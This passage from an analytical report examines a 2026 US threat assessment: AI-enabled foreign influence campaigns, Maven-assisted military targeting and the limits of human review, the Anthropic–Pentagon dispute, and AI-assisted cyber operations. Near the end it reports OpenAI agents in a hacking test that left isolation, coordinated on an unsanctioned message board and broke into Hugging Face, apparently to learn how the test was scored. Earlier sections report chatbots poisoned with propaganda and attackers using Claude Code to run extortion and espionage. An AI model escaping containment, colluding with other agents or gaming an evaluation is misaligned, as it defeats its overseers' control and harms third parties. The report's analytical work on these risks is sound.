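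Diplomacy might explain some of the omissions. The 2026 edition refers to a productive economic relationship with China and to possible collaboration with Russia, and the drafters may have wanted to avoid offending either country. But the edition also drops the passage on Iranian influence, although the United States was at war with Iran and had no reason to avoid offending it.

The subject disappeared for every country at once, which suggests a decision about the subject itself. It has long been awkward for Trump, who has repeatedly rejected the intelligence agencies' finding that Russia tried to help his 2016 campaign, as Drozdiak notes. The 2025 edition also appeared under Trump and still covered the subject, but Gabbard had been in office for only about five weeks when that text closed, and the drafters had probably written much of it before she could influence it. An oversight is unlikely,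 because the drafters reuse material. For example, a sentence on biotechnology and new biological threats passed from the 2024 edition to the 2026 one with few changes. The drafters also had two years of text on influence operations available and used almost none of it.

All of this evidence is circumstantial. No draft is public, and no official has said who removed the passages or whether any agency objected. The White House also continued to raise the subject of foreign meddling. In July 2026, in a televised address on threats to American elections, Trump accused China of having tried to influence the 2020 vote. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, he offered no evidence of disrupted elections or miscounted ballots, and the Chinese actions he cited consisted of legally acquiring voter rolls.

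### Foreign campaigns since the report

The day before the 2026 report appeared, Kaja Kallas, the European Union's foreign policy chief, said that AI had taken "cognitive warfare to the next level", according to Defense One. The companies whose models are used in such campaigns provide more detailed evidence.

On 8 October 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, announced that it had banned accounts behind a Russian and an Iranian campaign. According to Drozdiak, the Russian operators used ChatGPT to help set up a fake think tank and hire employees who did not know whom they were working for. They aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (October 2026) reports that they also forged documents and presented them as leaks, and that some of their claims spread far enough for officials to issue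 denials.

The Iranian operators wrote mainly about the war with the United States and sometimes about American politics. They invented seven journalists, and about a dozen news outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under those names, according to The Record. Their AI-written comments on social media appeared to attract little attention. The articles spread further, probably because real outlets lent them credibility. The publication figures do not show how many people read the articles or changed their minds. Both campaigns also relied on old methods, such as front organisations and false names, and AI made parts of the work cheaper.

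Elections outside the United States have been targets too. Drozdiak reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in September 2026 that it had disabled accounts that produced content for Russian state media. Some of it amplified fabricated claims about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, before the country's 2025 parliamentary elections.

Russian actors have also begun to target chatbots by publishing propaganda for them to find and repeat, so that users who ask innocent questions receive it as an ordinary answer. CASM Technology, a research laboratory, tested this in a study that the British think tank Demos published in July. Chatbots cited falsehoods from a propaganda group as legitimate in nearly 500 of 3,000 queries. That rate depends on the questions the researchers chose, so it may not reflect everyday use. The method could still be important because about half of American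 adults now use chatbots. The agencies described nothing like it in 2024 or 2025, when their examples were fakes that people would see directly.

Evidence that AI was used to interfere in the American midterms of 3 November 2026 is weaker than the headlines suggest. Drozdiak's article opens by saying that Russia, Iran and China were using AI to "turbocharge" disinformation ahead of the vote, citing people familiar with US intelligence and independent researchers. Two sentences later, it says that officials and researchers feared generative AI would be used against the midterms, but that it "wasn't clear" whether this was happening. Her sources said that influence campaigns were under way, with Russia trying to discredit lawmakers who support Ukraine, China targeting races that mattered for its relations with the United States, and Iran attacking trust in the electoral system. It is unclear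 how much of this work AI did. Leah Siskind of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies inferred from European cases that these countries were also using AI in the United States, which is reasonable but not based on observed use there.

The classified assessment of October supports the claim that the campaigns were real. *Democrat lawmakers say Russia is aiming to undermine party ahead of midterms* (Matishak, 2026) reports how two senior Democrats, Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, described it. They said the agencies had found Russian, Chinese, Iranian and North Korean influence efforts, with Russia trying to harm the Democratic Party, but had seen no country trying to hack election systems or change votes. Warner and Himes had an interest in publicising an attack on their own party, and the article does not mention AI. Still, their account is hard to reconcile with the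 idea that the subject was missing in March because the threat had faded. *Russia targets Democrats and Ukraine supporters ahead of midterms* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the two also said their access to intelligence had improved under Gabbard's successor, Jay Clayton.

Nobody can say whether such campaigns have ever decided an American election. The Council on Foreign Relations explains that too many things affect a voter's choice for researchers to isolate the effect of one campaign, so government investigations have focused on how common the campaigns are and how they work. The annual assessment used to give the public a little of that information. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cites sources who said the federal government was working less closely with states and companies before the midterms, just as AI was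 making deceptive messages cheaper.

Outsiders now depend heavily on what companies choose to disclose. Tisler's (2026) analysis for the Brennan Center for Justice, *AI Is Changing Foreign Election Influence*, draws on threat reports from technology firms and independent monitors, which he says offer only a "glimpse" of changing foreign tactics. OpenAI and Anthropic can detect misuse of their own services, but not what a propagandist does with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on private computers.

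## AI in military targeting and the demand for human control

The war against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, is a test of the agencies' claim that armed forces have used AI "to influence targeting and streamline decisionmaking". On 11 March, three days before the report's cut-off date, the American commander of the campaign confirmed that his forces were using AI.

### How the Maven Smart System works

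According to press reports, an important tool in the campaign was the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds. Maven is a decision-support system, meaning software that sorts information and proposes options, such as targets, for a person to decide on. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, followed the Army's 18th Airborne Corps as it developed the system in a series of exercises. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, explain what such systems do more generally. Both studies come from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). By their accounts, a strike planned with Maven goes through roughly these steps:

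1. The system collects data from military and commercial satellites, video, radar, intelligence reports and friendly units, and shows forces and targets on a map.
2. Computer-vision algorithms, which recognise objects in images, mark possible military targets. Intelligence analysts review the marked images.
3. Staff narrow the candidates down to lawful targets and rank them. The software can suggest which threats to deal with first.
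4. The software suggests which units are best placed to strike, and staff match munitions to the target.
5. The request goes up the chain of command, where a person approves or rejects it.
6. After approval, the system sends the target's details and the order to fire directly to the artillery's own computers, so nobody has to retype them.
7. Analysts examine the damage and store their findings in the system.

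Only part of the technology used in targeting is AI in the narrow sense, such as the machine learning that recognises objects in images. Much of the rest is ordinary software that replaces slow manual work. People make choices at several points, but the officer who approves a strike sees only the targets that earlier steps have let through, so an algorithm can influence targeting without making the final decision.

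The corps' first experiment with Maven, in August 2020, did not go especially well, but by 2022 the system was central to its targeting. Maven had 20,000 active users by 2025, and by early 2026 every combatant command, the headquarters that run American operations around the world, had licences. By early April the Pentagon had decided to make it a formal programme of record, according to CSET's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026). Maven was already widely deployed when the agencies advised reducing the risks before broad deployment.

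### The campaign against Iran

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said in a video that AI tools helped his forces "sift through vast amounts of data in seconds" and turned processes that used to take hours or even days into seconds. He added that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when. He did not name any AI system, but DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* says the military had reportedly been using Maven and Anthropic's Claude. According to IANS's *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*, Cooper said at a Pentagon briefing in April that he had met teams who used AI "every single day".

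This is good evidence for the agencies' claim because the commander responsible confirmed it on the record. It is much weaker evidence for their further comment that the use of AI marks "a significant shift in the nature of modern warfare", because the public figures do not show how much AI contributed.

Those figures mostly count targets. Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports that American forces hit more than 2,000 in the first days of the war, including 1,000 in the first 24 hours, and that Cooper described the effort as nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003. By 11 March the total had passed 5,500, or more than 450 a day. But the number of targets a force can hit also depends on its aircraft, its missiles and how long it has had to prepare. Planners had presumably chosen most of the first day's targets before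 the war began. AI may have helped them, but the speed of the strikes doesn't show that it did.

The process for planning air strikes is another reason for caution. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco explain that the standard cycle takes 72 hours from setting objectives to starting the missions, a timeline that dates from the Vietnam War. Planners must match each target with weapons, aircraft, crews and refuelling, and they have recently done much of the work on target lists in spreadsheets and slides. A separate process handles unexpected targets faster, but only a few at a time. The two researchers found several digital tools that help with parts of the cycle but none that appeared to manage all of it. Cooper's "seconds" therefore probably refer to particular tasks, such as searching through data, rather than the whole process from finding a target to bombing it.

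Cooper also gave no figures on mistakes. On the day of his statement, Al Jazeera's *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in war against Iran* reported that at least 1,300 people had been killed in Iran. It also reported growing calls for an independent investigation into the bombing of a school in southern Iran, which had killed more than 170 people, mostly children. A preliminary investigation found American forces responsible for the strike, according to The Truth International's *US confirms AI tools used in Iran war*. Cooper did not say in his statement whether AI had any part in selecting the school. To find out, investigators would have to establish who or what proposed the target, how old the data were and what the approving officer saw.

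### Twenty people instead of 2,000

The best-known measure of Maven's effect comes from the 18th Airborne Corps' Scarlet Dragon exercises. Probasco reported in 2024 that a targeting cell of about 20 people had matched the performance of the US cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff. Many regard the 2003 cell as the most efficient in US military history. The 2026 CSET study repeats the figure, but Probasco is one of its two authors, so it is not independent confirmation.

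The figure measures how many people a unit needs to process targets at a given level of performance. It does not show how many of the proposed targets were wrong, or how many of the wrong ones the smaller staff missed. A cell of 20 also has fewer people who might spot a mistake.

The exercises do not measure civilian harm because they begin with simulations and end with live rounds fired at practice targets, with no civilians living nearby. They also give the enemy less opportunity to hide, deceive or jam than a war does.

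The comparison also does not isolate the effect of AI, because the older system dates from two decades earlier. Maven gives Army units easy access to satellite images that are otherwise hard for them to get, and it passes requests along digitally. Both would save a good deal of work even if the software could not recognise targets. The figure strongly supports the "streamline decisionmaking" claim, but it provides little evidence about whether the decisions are better.

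### Ukraine and Gaza

Beyond the Iran campaign, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite Ukraine's Delta system and two Israeli systems, Gospel and Lavender, as examples of software that draws on many sources of intelligence to support military decisions, usually about targets. Ukraine has also built AI into drones. Carlos Perez, a security specialist interviewed by The Cipher Brief, thinks the United States is still learning in this area.

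The most detailed public allegations about human review concern Gaza. In April 2024 the magazine +972, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported that the army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. According to the officers, they sometimes spent only about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, although they knew that the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence. If the officers' account is right, a person approved every strike, but this review provided almost no safeguard against the system's errors.

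### What Pentagon policy requires

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The January 2023 version defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It does not ban such weapons, but it requires that they allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation.

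Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons twice, before development and again before the armed forces receive them. The deputy secretary can waive this review if the military need is urgent, and some defensive systems are exempt. Since the 1980s, the Patriot and Aegis air defence systems have been able to engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically once operators switch on that mode.

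The directive does not require a person to approve each shot, so Cooper's assurance that humans will "always" make the final decisions goes further than the policy. His assurance describes how he ran his campaign and does not bind the next commander.

The directive also has a gap. Its special review for autonomous weapons does not apply to Maven, because Maven cannot fire a weapon and a person approves each strike. Yet software that sends hundreds of proposals a day to busy officers could affect more lives than a drone that picks out one vehicle by itself.

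In a 9 January 2026 strategy that changed the emphasis of the Pentagon's wider AI policy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services allow "any lawful use". The order appears under a heading about replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism". According to The Cipher Brief, the strategy also says that moving too slowly is now a greater risk than moving imperfectly.

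### Whether human review at this speed is meaningful

Army leaders hope that Maven will help a unit make 1,000 good decisions an hour about whether to choose or dismiss a target. A single commander would have 3.6 seconds for each decision. If 20 people shared the work and only one person looked at each target, they would have 72 seconds for each. That may be enough time to dismiss an obvious mistake, such as a tractor that an algorithm has marked as a tank, but it is hardly enough to find out whether an old intelligence report about a building's use is still accurate.

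Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list several ways review can fail even without such a target. One is automation bias, the well-documented tendency to rely too much on a computer's answer. Officers may also stop cross-checking information because they assume the system has already done so. And commanders who see how fast the software works may cut the time and staff for the steps that still need human judgement.

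A confidence score from the software is only a partial remedy, because image classifiers can assign high confidence to wrong answers. Their performance also drops when conditions differ from the training data, for example when only low-resolution images are available. The two researchers write that no tools yet exist to detect most such failures automatically.

Some evidence also favors using AI in targeting. During Maven's development, soldiers noticed that weather changes had made an algorithm less accurate and worked with the developers to improve it. Faster software can also leave more time for review, if commanders choose to use it that way. Slower methods have had terrible results too. NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake in 1999, and an American aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco conclude that AI could reduce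 or increase harm to civilians, depending on how well leaders introduce it and oversee its use.

Human approval is thus a weak safeguard by itself. It helps only if reviewers have enough time and some information from outside the system they are checking. The most useful evidence would be how often reviewers reject a proposed target and how often they are right. Cooper's statement that humans are "always in the loop" includes neither figure.

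### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon and Anthropic came into open conflict in early 2026 over who sets the limits on military AI. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked the company to permit all lawful uses. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

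Anthropic's argument about weapons was mainly technical. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. Language models sometimes act against the goals of the people who trained them, and the risk grows when a model works as an agent with little supervision. On surveillance, the company argued that a promise to stay within the law was not enough, because AI allows surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

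The Pentagon answered that elected leaders and their appointees decide how the armed forces fight, and that a supplier must not have a veto. According to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, it also said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose. That assurance helps both sides' arguments. If the Pentagon had no such plans, it would have lost little by accepting the restrictions, but Anthropic would also have given up little by dropping them. The disagreement was about what the Pentagon might do later. No general American law bans autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive, but it could change a contract only with Anthropic's consent.

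The Pentagon's strongest practical objection was to the process for getting exceptions to Anthropic's limits. Under Secretary Emil Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had expected officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception. A commander under attack could hardly wait for such a call. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, argues more broadly that a supplier of essential AI creates operational uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses.

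However, Anthropic had less control than this suggests. It could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and it could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it, so its restrictions were only contractual. This gave the Pentagon less reason to fear interference. It also would have made the contract a modest safeguard, since Anthropic might never have learned of a breach.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it did not, he would declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, the day before the war with Iran began, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some others. Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation and told military contractors to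 end all business with Anthropic. Croxton (2026) points out in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* that the label normally goes to companies with suspected ties to hostile governments.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company on nearly every claim. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair process beforehand. The law at issue in her court defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and she held that Anthropic did not fit that definition.

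Lin based the ruling on a thin record. The government's entire rationale was a four-page memorandum by Michael, who called Anthropic "hostile" and warned that it could disable or alter Claude during an operation. By the time of the ruling, the government had largely abandoned the claim about access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. The government's behaviour also fitted poorly with a fear of sabotage. Two days after signing the memorandum, Michael wrote to Amodei about the contract, "I think we are very close here." In April, officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos. Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

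The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reached the opposite result on 25 September under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao held that the Pentagon "had ample support" for treating the continued use of Claude as a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In the judges' view, weighing the risks of a new technology was Hegseth's responsibility. The court had shown the same deference in April, when it weighed financial harm to one company against "judicial management" of how the Pentagon obtains vital AI during a war, and refused to suspend the designation.

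Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, her reason was that Anthropic "did" meet the law's definition of a supply chain risk. The word "not" is evidently missing, since otherwise she would have agreed with the majority.

The two rulings differ partly because the laws differ, but the judges also drew opposite conclusions from the opacity of AI models. Lin saw it as no reason to single out Anthropic, because all such models share it. At the hearing in May, Katsas and Rao suggested that a model's unpredictability, together with the government's distrust of its maker, could justify the designation, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box". Awkwardly for the Pentagon, this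 reasoning also supports Anthropic's claim that Claude is too unpredictable to choose whom to kill, since that task surely demands more predictability than use on the Pentagon's computers. Neither court had to decide whether AI is fit for that task.

### Where the case stands

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. It argues that the September ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motives (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). A bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported the request, warning that the ruling will "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, DefenseScoop, October 2026).

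The court had not announced a decision on the request by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast, but the conflict with the California ruling gives the judges another reason to take this one.

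For now the September ruling stands, so the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems under the 2018 law despite Anthropic's victory in California. The Pentagon has also been replacing the model, and *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported in September that it was close to finishing this for its classified work. Even if Anthropic wins a rehearing, the Pentagon does not have to buy from it again, and Hegseth told the company in February that other suppliers had never raised its concerns.

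## The August 2025 extortion case and AI in cyber operations

Gabbard gave Congress one example of AI in a cyber attack. She said that in August 2025 "cyber actors" used "an AI tool" to extort government bodies, health and emergency services, and religious institutions. She did not name the attackers or the tool. The tool was very probably Claude, which the Pentagon was removing from its own systems when she spoke.

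### How her example matches Anthropic's case

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's agent for writing and running programs, to steal data and demand money for keeping it secret. It reports that the criminal targeted at least 17 organisations, including some in health care, the emergency services, government and religion. Gabbard gave the same list but added "public health". ODNI has not named a company, but she was very likely describing the same case, because religious institutions are unusual hacking victims and a second operation with the same list in the same month is unlikely.

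Gabbard was most likely summarising a company's public report, in which case her testimony does not independently confirm it. The case is dated to August 2025, but Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) says the company identified the extortion in June. August therefore seems to be the month of publication rather than of the crime. If the agencies had investigated the case themselves, they would probably have dated it by the attacks.

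### What the criminal used AI for

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), the full account of the case, attributes the operation to one unnamed cybercriminal and blames no government. The criminal used Claude Code at every stage: to look for vulnerable organisations, collect passwords, get into networks, write malware and sort the stolen data. Claude also made choices that a person would normally make, such as which data to take and how much money to demand, basing the amount on the victims' financial records.

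The criminal threatened to publish victims' files, which included patient records, bank details and documents from a defence contractor. Ransomware groups usually lock files instead. Most of the demands were for between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, and a few were higher.

Anthropic concludes that AI let a single operator have the impact of a criminal team. The company can see how people use its model, so it has good evidence of the range of tasks but weaker evidence of the harm. It writes that the operation "potentially" affected 17 organisations, does not report whether any of them paid, and cannot show what the same person would have managed without AI. The criminal also supplied written instructions and a cover story about authorised security testing. In its November report, Anthropic described the humans in this case as "very much in the loop".

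Gabbard could have drawn on two other cases in the August report. In one, a criminal needed Claude to build working ransomware, then sold the ransomware to others for $400 to $1,200. In the other, North Korean operatives used Claude to get and keep remote programming jobs at large American companies, earning money for the regime. Such operatives used to need years of training, but Anthropic says AI has removed that need. ODNI (2026) warns about the same job fraud in the assessment's cyber section, which does not mention AI.

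### Why "China-run" is wrong

Gabbard identified the attackers only as "cyber actors", both in the prepared text that ODNI published and in her remarks to the House. Defense One incorrectly reported that she had described "a China-run data-extortion operation".

The little public evidence about the criminal's identity does not point to China either. Anthropic's reconstruction of the instructions to Claude includes a request to communicate in Russian. This suggests that the criminal speaks Russian, but does not establish that they are a Russian citizen or work for the Russian state.

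Defense One may have confused the extortion case with one of two others. Anthropic's August report has a separate chapter on a Chinese hacker, and in November the company blamed the Chinese state for a much larger campaign. A reader of the article would wrongly think the Director of National Intelligence had publicly accused China of using AI in an attack.

### The espionage campaign GTG-1002

GTG-1002 is Anthropic's name for a group that it says worked for the Chinese state. Anthropic detected the group's campaign in mid-September 2025 and disclosed it in November. The group sought intelligence rather than ransom. It targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a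 ton of human work* gives the number of organisations breached as at least 30, confusing targets with victims.

Claude did much more on its own than in the extortion case. Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, meaning the individual steps of an intrusion. People chose the targets and approved each escalation. In one of the company's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

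That percentage measures the amount of work, not its difficulty. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the hardest part was building the software that directed Claude, which people did. He thought that without Claude the campaign would have taken a team of about ten. Claude also made mistakes that took up the group's time. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so people had to check its results.

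Critics mostly objected to the lack of evidence. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that help other defenders recognise an attacker. Klein replied that the company had shared them privately with technology firms and research labs. This helps those partners, but outsiders still can't check Anthropic's account. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, gave Anthropic credit for the disclosure but said nobody outside the company knew which tasks AI had accelerated or how often humans had to intervene.

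Beaumont also objected that the techniques were all off-the-shelf. Anthropic agrees that the group relied mostly on standard tools, but concludes that if a model can combine ordinary tools into a serious campaign, many more groups could do the same.

The attribution to China is plausible but rests largely on the company's word. Klein cited overlaps with the infrastructure and behaviour of earlier Chinese state hackers, and targets that would have interested China's Ministry of State Security. The operators also kept office hours, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. Hackers can fake this kind of schedule fairly easily. The overlaps are better evidence, but they are not public, and Klein said there was more evidence he could not disclose.

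Tiffany Saade, a researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American model whose maker watches for misuse. She suggested they may have wanted to be seen. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published in September 2026, calls the campaign "suspected state-sponsored", a more cautious phrase than the company used in 2025.

GTG-1002 would have been a stronger example for Gabbard than the extortion case, because it involved a foreign state and the AI worked far more independently. It had been public for four months when she testified. She has not explained why she didn't use it. The agencies may have doubted the attribution, or she may have wanted to avoid accusing China while the administration was seeking better relations.

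### What the models can do

Gabbard forecast that AI "will likely accelerate" cyber threats. Her forecast's accuracy depends partly on how fast the models are improving. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has measured this on simulated company networks.

In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. AISI then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models broke into the network without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in.

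GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The test was easier than a real attack because no security team was watching the network and a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI had also switched off the model's safeguards. A criminal would have to get around them, steal the model, or wait for an open-weight model of similar ability.

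The security firm Irregular found large gains too, but also a limit. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the firm compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on real software and hardware (FrontierCyber) and on complete attacks from planning to recovery from failures (CyScenarioBench):

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
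| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | None solved | None solved |
| CyScenarioBench, average | 27% | 59% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard tasks than on the easy ones, so the difficulty labels may be a poor measure of how hard a task is for a model. But the newer model improved at every difficulty level except the highest.

AI cyber capability has improved faster than testers expected. AISI estimates the length of task a model can complete with 80 per cent reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The first rate means growth of nearly threefold a year, and the second nearly sixfold. Newer models have since exceeded the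 projections.

### Whether attacks have increased

Anthropic's September 2026 report gives the best public evidence that attackers are using these abilities. The company writes that the approach it first saw in GTG-1002 had spread to every class of actor it investigated between December 2025 and August 2026. A Russian espionage group, which Anthropic links to the known group Midnight Blizzard, used Claude for tasks from choosing phishing targets to sorting stolen files. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. In a criminal operation, AI agents did nearly all the work of stealing login data for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours. People still chose the targets and reviewed what the agents stole.

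Anthropic says it picked its most notable cases, not typical ones, so they show what attackers can do with AI but not how often they do it. Anthropic gives a rough idea of how often in a separate study of 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. That count covers only the misuse Anthropic noticed on its own models.

Governments have also become more worried. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would fundamentally transform cyber attack and defence, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months". Three months earlier, the American agencies had written in the assessment only that AI had the "potential" to influence cyber operations.

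The expected wave of attacks had not arrived by the autumn. Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (September 2026) reported that software makers had issued fixes at record rates since June without a comparable rise in attacks. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), still saw a "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in incidents in the coming months. Experts had not yet seen exploitation increase in line with the number of flaws found, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (November 2026).

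Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that by mid-November, the public records for 2026 contained more than 100,000 software flaws, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 per cent. If that percentage is right, attackers used about 1,400 different flaws in 2026, compared with about 700 the year before. This is hard to reconcile with the British statements, unless officials were counting attacks. A single flaw can be used in one attack or in thousands, so the number of attacks need not rise with the number of flaws exploited.

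Gabbard's forecast is therefore right about speed, since attackers can now do in hours what used to take a team much longer. It is not yet clear that AI has increased the total harm. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) separates speed from harm better. It says AI is "highly likely" to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors, and unlikely to fundamentally change their goals.

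### The Binance theft

The largest theft of the autumn shows how hard it can be to isolate AI's contribution. In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft...* (2026). The amount was about three times the $2 billion in cryptocurrency that Gabbard had told Congress North Korea probably stole in 2025.

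Binance's investigators described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool, according to a November report by Futurism. The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that Binance's tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

If Segal is right, the theft supports the concern that companies create new weaknesses when they give AI tools access to valuable systems, but it does little to support the forecast that AI will accelerate attacks. In March, neither Gabbard nor the agencies mentioned the risk of giving AI tools such access. The agencies did warn about North Korea's growing use of human insiders to get past security, and the sham interviews at least resemble that method.

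### The break-in at Hugging Face

In March Gabbard also warned of autonomous machines that "may threaten" Americans' interests. Four months later, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, although nobody had told them to attack the company.

METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, investigated the break-in. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), it found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

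The case supports the central part of Gabbard's warning, because AI agents harmed an American company without anyone ordering them to. The agents belonged to an American developer, not an enemy, which is one answer to the question of whose machines she meant. But "threaten" suggests hostility, whereas METR found that the agents were trying to do well on a test and that an outside company's security did not stop them. People had given them a hacking task and failed to isolate them.

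OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". On 16 November California sued the company, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable, according to *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (Los Angeles Times, 2026).

Martin writes that models from Google, Anthropic and Meta, like OpenAI's, reached real-world systems during security tests over the summer. The agencies advise reducing the risk of autonomy before AI is "broadly deployed", but the agents at Hugging Face were still in testing, so a developer who followed the advice exactly could have had the same accident.

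### Attackers and defenders

Gabbard told Congress that both attackers and defenders would use AI to become faster and more effective. Horne said AI was helping defenders find and fix flaws faster than ever, and that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month. Anthropic used Claude to analyse the data from its investigation of GTG-1002. The British government is also trying out frontier models in its cyber defence, according to *When AI Leaves the Lab*.

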